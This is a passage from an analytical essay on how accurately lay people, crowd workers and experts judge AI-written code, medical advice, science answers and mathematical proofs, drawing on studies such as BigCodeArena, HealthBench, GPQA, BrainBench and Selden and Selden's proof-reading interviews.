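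Disagreement about taste can make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose that in 60% of pairs only one program works, and raters always choose it. In the other 40% both work, and each rater chooses by taste, which amounts to a coin flip. The raters will agree 80% of the time. The formula for independent errors would put their accuracy at 89%, although they never choose a broken program over a working one. Taste probably explains some of the disagreement on BigCodeArena, because Zhuo and colleagues trace most of it to pairs in which both programs ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

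A vote doesn't show why the rater preferred one program, so developers who want votes to measure correctness could ask raters to judge correctness and style separately, then discard pairs in which both programs work.

### Code too long for one reviewer

Most of these experiments used very short programs. The answers in McAleese and colleagues' data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and reviewers typically spent 50 minutes on each. At that pace, a 500-line change would take more than ten hours to review, assuming about ten tokens per line. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, allowed up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, equivalent to 65 minutes for 500 lines. Both times are far longer than the half minute most BigCodeArena visitors spent trying out a program.

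Missing context can also make code hard to judge. The eye-tracking experiment left out lines that depended on other files so that its files would fit into ten minutes. In a real project, a change can look correct by itself and still break something in another file, as some of the changes in METR's study did. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar named missing context and frequent switching between tasks as key problems in their reviews. METR's maintainers knew their projects well, but the human fixes in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

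A rater comparing two long programs in limited time will probably run both and vote on what appears on the screen. A quick run shows a smaller share of a longer program's behaviour, so the vote will depend more on appearance. Raters may still agree with each other just as often.

OpenAI has responded by giving models more of the code to read. It found that its automated reviewer caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that the company uses such a reviewer on every internal code change and that 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much. Developers can only react to the comments they receive, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many faults both they and the reviewer missed. Measuring that would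 require planting known bugs in large projects, as McAleese and colleagues did in short programs.

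## Medicine: patients, trained annotators and physicians

Raters can't test medical advice on patients the way they can run a program to see whether it works, so studies of medical answers usually use physicians' judgments as the reference label. Lay readers are poor at telling which answers physicians would approve, and physicians often disagree with each other.

### Lay readers and answers of doubtful accuracy

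For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 patients' questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

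The lay participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site. Each read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and imagined themselves as the patient when asked what they would do next. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer.

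| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Source guessed correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |

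People couldn't tell the sources apart, and they were about equally confident (close to 4 out of 5) whether they guessed right or wrong. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. They also rated them above the low-accuracy AI answers on all three, but those differences were not statistically significant. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

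Taken at face value, the false acceptance rate is 87%. On a test with equal numbers of high- and low-accuracy answers, these participants would be right (0.95 + 0.13)/2 = 54% of the time (0.08 after correction for guessing). The signal detection formula gives a d′ of 1.65 − 1.13 = 0.52, which implies about 64% accuracy in pairwise comparisons (0.29 after correction). Both figures are rough because there were only 30 answers of each kind. A few unusual answers could have produced the whole eight-point gap between 95% and 87%, so the data are also compatible with pure guessing.

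One question suggests why the task is hard. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of the condition, and GPT-3's sounds suitably cautious.

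### What the physicians knew

The 87% probably overstates how often people accepted false statements. Physicians were supposed to choose "maybe" if the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the patient's situation. An answer with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" went into the low-accuracy group even though no physician had found an error in it, so a lay reader who called it valid wasn't clearly wrong.

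The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. Shekar and colleagues had three of the four rate the doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, while six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing it. Those six found no significant difference between AI and doctors' answers in accuracy, completeness or strength (how definite the advice was). The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three measures.

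Different people did the blind and labelled ratings, which complicates the comparison. A generally strict physician would mark down both kinds of answer, so strictness alone can't explain the result. But the labelled group had only three physicians, and a personal distrust of AI in one or two of them might explain it. In any case, physicians rating blind might well have moved some of the low-accuracy answers into the high-accuracy group. Bias against AI answers matters less for RLHF, where both answers normally come from a model.

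Lay people also responded to labels, though less. In a third experiment, 100 participants were told, truthfully or not, that the answers they rated came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trust under the "doctor" label and 4.10 under each of the other two. The doctors' own answers scored 4.15 under the "doctor" label and 3.75 under "doctor assisted by AI". Both differences were significant. The label did not significantly affect trust in low-accuracy answers, and it had little effect on other ratings.

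The physicians' blind ratings also weaken any claim that lay people were wrong to prefer the AI answers to the doctors'. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors answer questions on such forums as volunteers and may not do their best work there. One reply in the sample, on how a football player should tape his fingers, is full of misspellings.

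The participants were not patients, and most were under 50. Someone with the condition might read more carefully or already know more about it. GPT-3 is also long out of date. A current model would make fewer errors, but those errors would probably be harder to spot.

### One crowd, three tasks

Lay readers had no training for that task. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used raters with expertise between that of lay readers and physicians. They were 933 contributors to Centaur Labs, a platform that screens people for medical knowledge. They checked a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions for three kinds of problem: off-topic images, such as X-rays or slides full of text; near duplicates, which are two versions of one photograph or two shots of the same lesion; and label errors, which are diagnoses that are clearly wrong for the picture.

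The workers received written instructions with examples, and immediate feedback on a few hundred images that experts had already judged. Three practising dermatologists then followed the same instructions to check 400 items for each kind of problem. The workers' combined verdict matched the dermatologists' majority verdict on 96% of the items for off-topic images and near duplicates, but on only 67% for label errors.

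The 96% and the 67% come from the same study, where recruitment, pay, training, question format and the choice of experts stayed nearly the same, so these are unlikely to explain the gap. The main change was what the workers had to know. Anyone can recognize two almost identical photographs, but rejecting a diagnosis takes some idea of what the disease looks like, and the collection covers 114 diseases.

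The raw percentages can still mislead, because some problems are much rarer than others. The third column below shows how often a worker who never flagged anything would match the dermatologists, assuming the dermatologists flagged the same share of items as in the whole dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, in the last column, measures agreement as kappa does but allows more than two raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

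| Problem | Share of dataset flagged | Match from flagging nothing | Crowd's actual match | Dermatologists' alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near duplicates | 21% | 79% | 96% | 0.91 |
| Off-topic images | 4% | 96% | 96% | 0.60 |
| Label errors | 32% | 68% | 67% | 0.42 |

The result for off-topic images is therefore weak evidence about skill, but the contrast between near duplicates and label errors is well supported. If both groups flagged items at the rates in the table, the crowd's kappa with the dermatologists would be almost 0.9 for near duplicates and about 0.24 for label errors.

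Random errors by the dermatologists explain very little of the drop. Their alpha of 0.42 is low, and at these rates it means that two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, each would be right about 85% of the time and a majority of three about 94%. A crowd that matched such a majority on 67% of items would have a true accuracy of about 69%. If the dermatologists shared mistakes, the crowd's true accuracy could be higher or lower.

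The 67% is also what the crowd achieved after pooling an average of ten votes per item. Gröger and colleagues pooled the votes by estimating an ability c for each worker and a value b for each item, rather than by taking a simple majority. They modelled the chance of a "yes" vote as σ(c × b). The sign of b gives the verdict, and a value near zero marks a hard item. A worker with zero ability votes at random, while one with high ability nearly always votes for the verdict that b implies.

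This method gives careless workers less influence, but it must assume that most workers are better than chance. If most of them share a misconception about a disease, the model will label the misconception as correct and assign low ability scores to the few who know better.

CleanPatrick measures judgments of images and diagnoses, not of a chatbot's answers, so the percentages don't carry over directly to RLHF, though the direction of the change probably does.

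### How far physicians agree

Physicians are the obvious alternative to crowd raters, but their judgments are a weaker standard than the term "reference label" suggests. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1, which grades the answers, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

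Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and nearly every case had exactly two graders, so two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people grading at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

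OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, depending on the topic. These figures are probably lower because the score gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so physicians get less credit for agreeing on the many criteria that answers meet. All these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If every criterion had one right verdict, 22.5% disagreement would mean an average accuracy of at most 89%.

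Differences in physicians' overall leniency are not the main cause of their disagreement. They account for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also did not agree more when grading within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded.

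Missing information matters more. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

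Some of the remainder may come from physicians disagreeing with themselves. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read the same breast biopsies. For atypia, a borderline finding, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time.

OpenAI's successor benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, covers questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write the scoring criteria for each example and resolve their disagreements over three phases. This should give a more stable reference label, but the agreed criteria don't show how often physicians would have agreed without discussion.

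The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on this benchmark even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. A further difficulty for physicians as raters, then, is that they are often judging answers better than the ones they would write.

### Where clinicians expect to disagree

Psychiatry is a harder test, because more than one decision can be defensible. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduced MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about everyday mental healthcare. The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring each have one correct answer. The 57 questions on triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and where) and documentation (how to record or bill for a visit) are ambiguous by design.

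Eight clinicians rated every option on these 57 questions from 0 to 100 for validity, giving 657 sets of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8, depending on the question. A value below zero means the clinicians agreed less than they would by chance, but with so few raters per question, a slightly negative value may just be noise.

Lamparth and colleagues wanted questions on which experts would differ, so these figures don't estimate disagreement across psychiatry. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with the reference label too. The option that a question's author considered best was always among their top three, but it wasn't always first. Most questions also had one or two options that were plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code. A rater could reliably reject those and still look inaccurate when choosing among the rest.

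MENTAT and HealthBench gave physicians different tasks, so MENTAT's results need not contradict HealthBench's finding that genuine medical ambiguity didn't raise disagreement. HealthBench graders can agree that an answer is suitably cautious about an uncertain diagnosis without settling the diagnosis. Their disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, on the group of criteria about hedging. Clinicians using MENTAT have to rate how good each decision is. Picking the better of two treatment plans is closer to the MENTAT task.

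### Using advice is not rating it

An Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), is sometimes read as evidence that people can't judge chatbots' answers to medical questions. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, were given descriptions of everyday medical problems. They had to name the conditions they had considered and decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

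When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions.

The trial measured how well people used advice, not how well they rated it. Raters are given a complete question and answer, but these participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. In the rest, even a participant who could judge answers perfectly would have failed.

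One part of the trial comes close to testing how well participants judged the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well. The comparison is imperfect because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves, but the result fits the weak discrimination that Shekar and colleagues found.

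One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another said they held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions, a sensible check that someone rating a finished answer can't make.

### Clarity is part of good advice

It would be unfair to judge patients' votes only on medical accuracy, because they may also reflect how clear and tactful an answer is, which physicians' accuracy scores leave out. An accurate answer may do no good if the patient can't follow it, and an abrupt one may put a frightened person off seeking help.

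Many evaluations by physicians do cover clarity. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that evaluators rated six qualities, including clarity, accuracy and safety. HealthBench also scores communication. But the evaluators in the reviewed studies were most often clinicians from one specialty, in panels of five or fewer, and clinicians' opinions of what patients will understand can't replace asking patients.

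The objection helps explain why participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues preferred AI answers to doctors' answers, since they understood the doctors' answers less well than either kind of AI answer. It is much less able to explain why they didn't reliably reject the low-accuracy AI answers, because they understood the high- and low-accuracy answers about equally well (4.58 and 4.48). The questions were also about the answers' validity and trustworthiness, not about whether they were pleasant to read.

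As with code, a single overall vote can't separate these judgments, and it will mostly reward style if raters can judge style more easily than substance. Patients could instead report whether they understood an answer and what they would do next, and physicians could judge whether doing that would be safe. A clear explanation would then earn credit only if the advice was sound.

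## Science: graduate questions and predictions of results

How much expertise helps is easier to measure in graduate-level science than in medicine, because science questions usually have one right answer, while physicians often disagree about what a good answer would look like. The best-known test is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues at New York University released in 2023. It measures how often experts and non-experts can answer hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, not how well they judge answers written by a model.

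### How GPQA was made

People who held or were pursuing PhDs wrote GPQA's four-option questions in their own fields. Another expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the revised version. Three non-experts, described in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* as PhD candidates in other subjects, then tried to answer it. They could search the web freely, spent more than half an hour per question on average, and earned large bonuses for correct answers. Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

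Experts answered 65% of the graduate science questions correctly and non-experts 34%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would give 25%, so the non-experts scored only nine points above chance, although they were clever, well paid and spent half an hour searching. Corrected for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, experts scored 0.53 and non-experts 0.12.

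Some summaries report the experts' accuracy as 74% instead of 65%. Rein's team read every response in which an expert disagreed with the question's writer, and in a quarter of those cases the expert had admitted or described a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement adds about 9 points. The higher figure estimates how many questions have an answer that experts accept, which is useful for judging the test. But 65% is the better figure for judging raters, because a rater who makes a careless mistake still gives the wrong answer.

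### Which questions the figures describe

The 65% and 74% figures cover every question the team collected, before filtering, and the 34% figure appears to as well. Most leaderboards use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. A question could enter Diamond only if most of its non-experts answered it incorrectly, and either both experts answered it correctly or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

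Leaderboards sometimes give the 34% as the non-expert score on Diamond, but that score can't exceed 33%, because at most one of the three non-experts got each Diamond question right. Selecting questions this way also makes non-experts look worse than they are. If each had a 34% chance of getting any question right, they would average about 20% on the questions that at least two of the three missed. That is below chance, even though nothing misled them.

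Selecting the questions also inflated the experts' scores. LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists their accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, but their own answers had helped determine which questions were included. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes later recruiting new PhD experts to answer the questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new experts' specialties matched the questions' subfields less closely.

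In 2024 OpenAI's o1 became the first model to beat those experts, with 78%. By September 2026 the three best models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard scored about 95%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. If a model is right 95% of the time, an expert is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the model is right in 89% of the cases where only one of them is. So a single expert's own answer is now a poor check on a strong model.

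### Is judging easier than answering?

A rater reads a finished answer, usually with an explanation, which could help a non-expert a lot. If the explanation names a proposed reaction, the rater at least knows what to look up. Experts can also take shortcuts. One who had missed a GPQA question on quantum computing remarked that the solver could have skipped the calculation and eliminated the options that violated basic mathematical conditions.

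GPQA's non-experts had four options to choose from, so their 34% accuracy already includes some of the benefit of checking answers rather than producing them. A model would also give them an argument for its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. If people either know an answer or guess, and the arguments make no difference, GPQA's scores imply that non-experts would pick the right answer over a single wrong one 56% of the time and experts 77%. Good explanations would raise those figures, but a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could push non-experts below 50%, and we can't tell from GPQA which effect is larger.

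Finding the flaw in an argument is hard even for specialists. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators read 18 model-written, step-by-step solutions to physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed only 43% of the time on which step first went wrong, or 64% if neighbouring steps count as a match. This was a small pilot that measured agreement rather than accuracy, but it suggests that physicists can often sense that a solution contains an error without agreeing on where it is.

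The main dataset contained 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 of which had an error in the steps leading to it. In any study whose reference label covers only the final answer, a rater who reads every step and rightly rejects those 24 would look less accurate than one who checks only the answer and accepts them all.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also write the answer keys, and they make mistakes. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, an older and less specialised test. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that at least 90% of GPQA Diamond questions are valid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to find questions where strong models converge on an option other than the official answer, and it flags six of 165 Diamond questions. Some of those official answers may be wrong,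 or the wrong options may be plausible enough to fool models as well as people.

The problem is much worse in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions contributed by experts. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, the research company FutureHouse found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted directly with published evidence. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 official answers incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by Yale physicists, found 86 of 202 physics questions defective.

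The two physics figures differ partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted questions that were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. Yeadon and colleagues describe one such question, about how many cycles of stress a material can withstand. Answering it requires assuming an upper limit. The answer key uses ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard, so a model or a careful human who chose one million would lose the mark.

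The organisers' selection method probably increased the share of faulty questions. They admitted a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones would survive, so 21% of the test would be faulty. According to the FutureHouse audit, reviewers also didn't have to verify an explanation that would take more than five minutes to check. GPQA also selected for difficulty, but it required other experts to agree with the key, which should have removed most wrong keys.

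In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam. They accepted 668 questions as released and repaired 1,143, some of which had faults only in the written explanation. They couldn't settle the other 689, sometimes because they lacked the right specialist or because experts still disagreed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer they had changed.

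These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the auditors used models to help find the faults. Ansari and colleagues examined only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, then excluded the defective ones. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Deleting any 86 failures from 202 questions would raise it to about 82%, so the rise can't confirm that the deletions were right.

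CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is a better case. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. But they consulted the model's responses during the audit, and a convincing response could in principle have influenced their view of the answer key.

Errors in the answer key also shrink the measured differences between raters. Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and a non-expert 60%, but the key is wrong for 16% of pairs. Their measured scores would be 77% and 57%, so a 30-point gap would shrink to 20. Rankings may be less affected. Epoch AI's corrections to a mathematics test raised scores but left the order of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

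### Picking the real result

The experiment supplies the correct answer to a prediction, so nobody has to write an answer key. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used this to build BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the findings, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. Participants saw both versions and had to pick the real one.

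This is similar to the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF, but it is a cleaner test of knowledge in one respect. The two versions have nearly the same length and tone, so a rater can't just choose the longer or more confident one.

The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis, who had an average of ten years' experience, chose correctly 63.4% of the time. When Luo and colleagues kept only the responses in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that abstract, accuracy rose to 66.2%. That subset can contain only about 200 judgments, which gives a margin of error of more than six points, so the improvement may be noise. Self-rated expertise is also a rough measure. The study had no lay group for comparison, so it can't show how much the neuroscientists' training helped them. Their accuracy did rise with their confidence, which suggests they had some idea of when they were right.

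Language models averaged 81.4% on the same task. Each model's answer was the version whose text was more predictable to the model. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods. Even a very small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on neuroscience papers scored 63%, about the same as the human experts.

### Which research idea will work

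Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts to pick the better of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules. An idea counted as better if it had won on more benchmarks in a published paper. Five researchers judged the pairs in each of five topics, for a total of 25 researchers and 45 pairs. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their assigned topic. The group spent nine minutes on a typical pair.

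The majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true accuracy could be 60% or no better than guessing. The pairs also seem to have been harder than average. The paper's introduction calls them a "challenging" subset, and a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results scored 64.4% on them, compared with 77% on the full test.

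Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60.0%, which they calculated by keeping only the best researcher in each topic. But they chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs. If five people flipped coins on nine pairs each, the highest scorer would average about 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that some of the researchers had real skill.

The researchers matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, if each person's vote counts towards it. With 45 pairs, the six-point difference is unlikely to be chance, so the researchers did share some opinions about what makes an idea promising, but those opinions didn't help them pick winners. One was apparently a preference for complex mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that on pairs where the more mathematical idea had lost, people often chose it anyway.

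### Settled answers and unknown results

| Task | People | Accuracy | Guessing | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, all questions collected | Experts | 65% | 25% | 0.53 |
| GPQA, all questions collected | Non-experts | 34% | 25% | 0.12 |
| BrainBench | Neuroscientists | 63.4% | 50% | 0.27 |
| BrainBench | Top fifth by self-rated expertise | 66.2% | 50% | 0.32 |
| AI research ideas | Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 50% | −0.02 |

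Experts did best where the answers were already known. This is a plausible reason for their higher accuracy, but the table can't prove it because the tasks also differ in subject, format and selection. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry has learned either the answer to a settled chemistry question or a method for finding it, and can check the result. But when a drug is untested, the same training often suggests good reasons both for and against expecting it to work.

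Predicting results is difficult partly because of chance. Luo and colleagues note that a single neuroscience study can be noisy and may not replicate, so a sound prediction will sometimes be marked wrong because the published result was a fluke. But chance can't explain all the errors, since models made only about half as many as neuroscientists on the same abstracts. Unless the models detected subtle traces of the editing, the text contained useful evidence that the experts missed, perhaps because thousands of papers may bear on one experiment and nobody has read them all.

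Researchers also get little practice at predicting results. In an earlier project that Wen and colleagues drew on, experts took an average of 103 hours to carry out one idea. Researchers rarely find out whether an idea they rejected would have worked, so they have few chances to correct a mistaken taste for elegant mathematics.

A model can practice predicting results by training on published ones. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance at comparing research ideas before this training, and scored 77% after training on 6,000 past comparisons, without any expert votes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. The approach only works where someone has already run the experiments.

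## Mathematics: deciding whether a proof is valid

A reader should be able to check a mathematical proof without experiments, using only the text and established results, so a rater who accepts a faulty proof has usually misread something or failed to check it. Mathematicians also have a reputation for agreeing about which proofs are valid, which should make the reference labels more reliable than in medicine.

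The studies of students and mathematicians below measure judging, while those of AI-written proofs mostly measure agreement between graders.

### Four arguments for one theorem

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Four were mathematics majors and four were preparing to teach secondary school mathematics. Each read four short arguments for the theorem that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test, and only one is valid.

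The valid argument supposes that n is not a multiple of 3. Then n must be 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k, and squaring gives

(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and (3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Both squares are one more than a multiple of 3, so n² isn't a multiple of 3 either. Therefore, if n² is a multiple of 3, so is n.

Another argument begins by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3. The next step is "Then n = 3m", which gives n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but writing n = 3m assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Apart from a slip in its last line, the argument proves the converse: if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². The converse is also true, but proving it doesn't prove the original statement. For example, every multiple of 6 is even, but not every even number is a multiple of 6.

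On first reading, four of the eight students accepted the converse argument, two rejected it and two were unsure. One who accepted it wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". The students mostly checked calculations and notation, and seldom asked whether an argument started from the right assumption and reached the right conclusion. Only two noticed that the converse argument proved the converse, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

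The other two arguments are also faulty. One goes from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. The other needlessly splits the problem into odd and even numbers and writes a general odd number as 3n + 1, which is even when n is 1. Most students spent a long time on that formula, although the more serious fault was that the argument never justified its conclusion. One student studied the argument for 15 minutes and then accepted it, objecting only to the notation.

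### Did the students do no better than chance?

Selden and Selden recorded each student's verdicts at the beginning and end of two readings, giving 32 judgments at each point. The last column below excludes the judgments on which students were unsure.

| Point in the interview | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Right, as a share of all 32 | Right, as a share of firm verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
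| First reading, start | 15 | 8 | 9 | 47% | 65% |
| First reading, end | 18 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 67% |
| Second reading, start | 23 | 7 | 2 | 72% | 77% |
| Second reading, end | 26 | 6 | 0 | 81% | 81% |

The students in the first row were right in 65% of the 23 judgments where they chose an answer. If they had flipped a coin for the nine they marked "unsure", they would have averaged 61% overall. Later papers usually say that these students performed at chance level, but that counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. The results don't show that the students guessed, although the sample is too small to rule it out, since 23 coin flips produce at least 15 heads about one time in ten.

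All the students' errors on first reading were acceptances of faulty arguments. They accepted 8 of the 18 faulty arguments on which they gave a firm verdict, a false acceptance rate of 44%. By the end they accepted 6 of 24, or 25%, and all eight students accepted the valid proof.

Part of the improvement came from the interviewer, who was also the students' instructor and who asked questions and encouraged them to keep thinking, but never revealed which arguments were valid. One student called the converse argument a proof, talked it through, sat in silence for 30 seconds and then said it wasn't one. A rater working alone has nobody to prompt a second look, so the 81% probably overstates the accuracy of ordinary rating.

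### Students and mathematicians compared

Two later studies gave the same four arguments to research mathematicians. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, interviewed eight mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared 12 mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. Their participants read the arguments on a screen, without an interviewer in the room. The table shows how many people accepted each argument.

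| Argument | Selden and Selden's students, first reading | Inglis and Alcock's students | Weber's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid proof | 5 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Converse | 4 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Missing reason | 1 of 8 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Odd and even cases | 3 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |

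Inglis and Alcock also used a faulty proof about prime numbers, bringing the number of arguments with clear mistakes to three. The mathematicians rejected these arguments in all 36 of their judgments, while the undergraduates rejected them in 26 of 54, or 48%. Haste is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly.

The undergraduates accepted the converse argument as often as the valid proof, but only 4 of the 18 accepted the argument with the missing reason. Perhaps they rejected it because they could see that they didn't follow it, whereas they could follow the algebra in every line of the converse argument. If so, raters are most likely to accept a faulty proof when it is easy to read.

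On the original four arguments, the undergraduates gave the same verdict as Selden and Selden in 57% of cases, and the mathematicians did so in 79%. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.14 and 0.58. The mathematicians' score understates their skill, because all of their apparent errors were on the valid proof and the argument with the missing reason, where they had some grounds for disagreeing with Selden and Selden's verdict.

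### Formulae, words and the steps between lines

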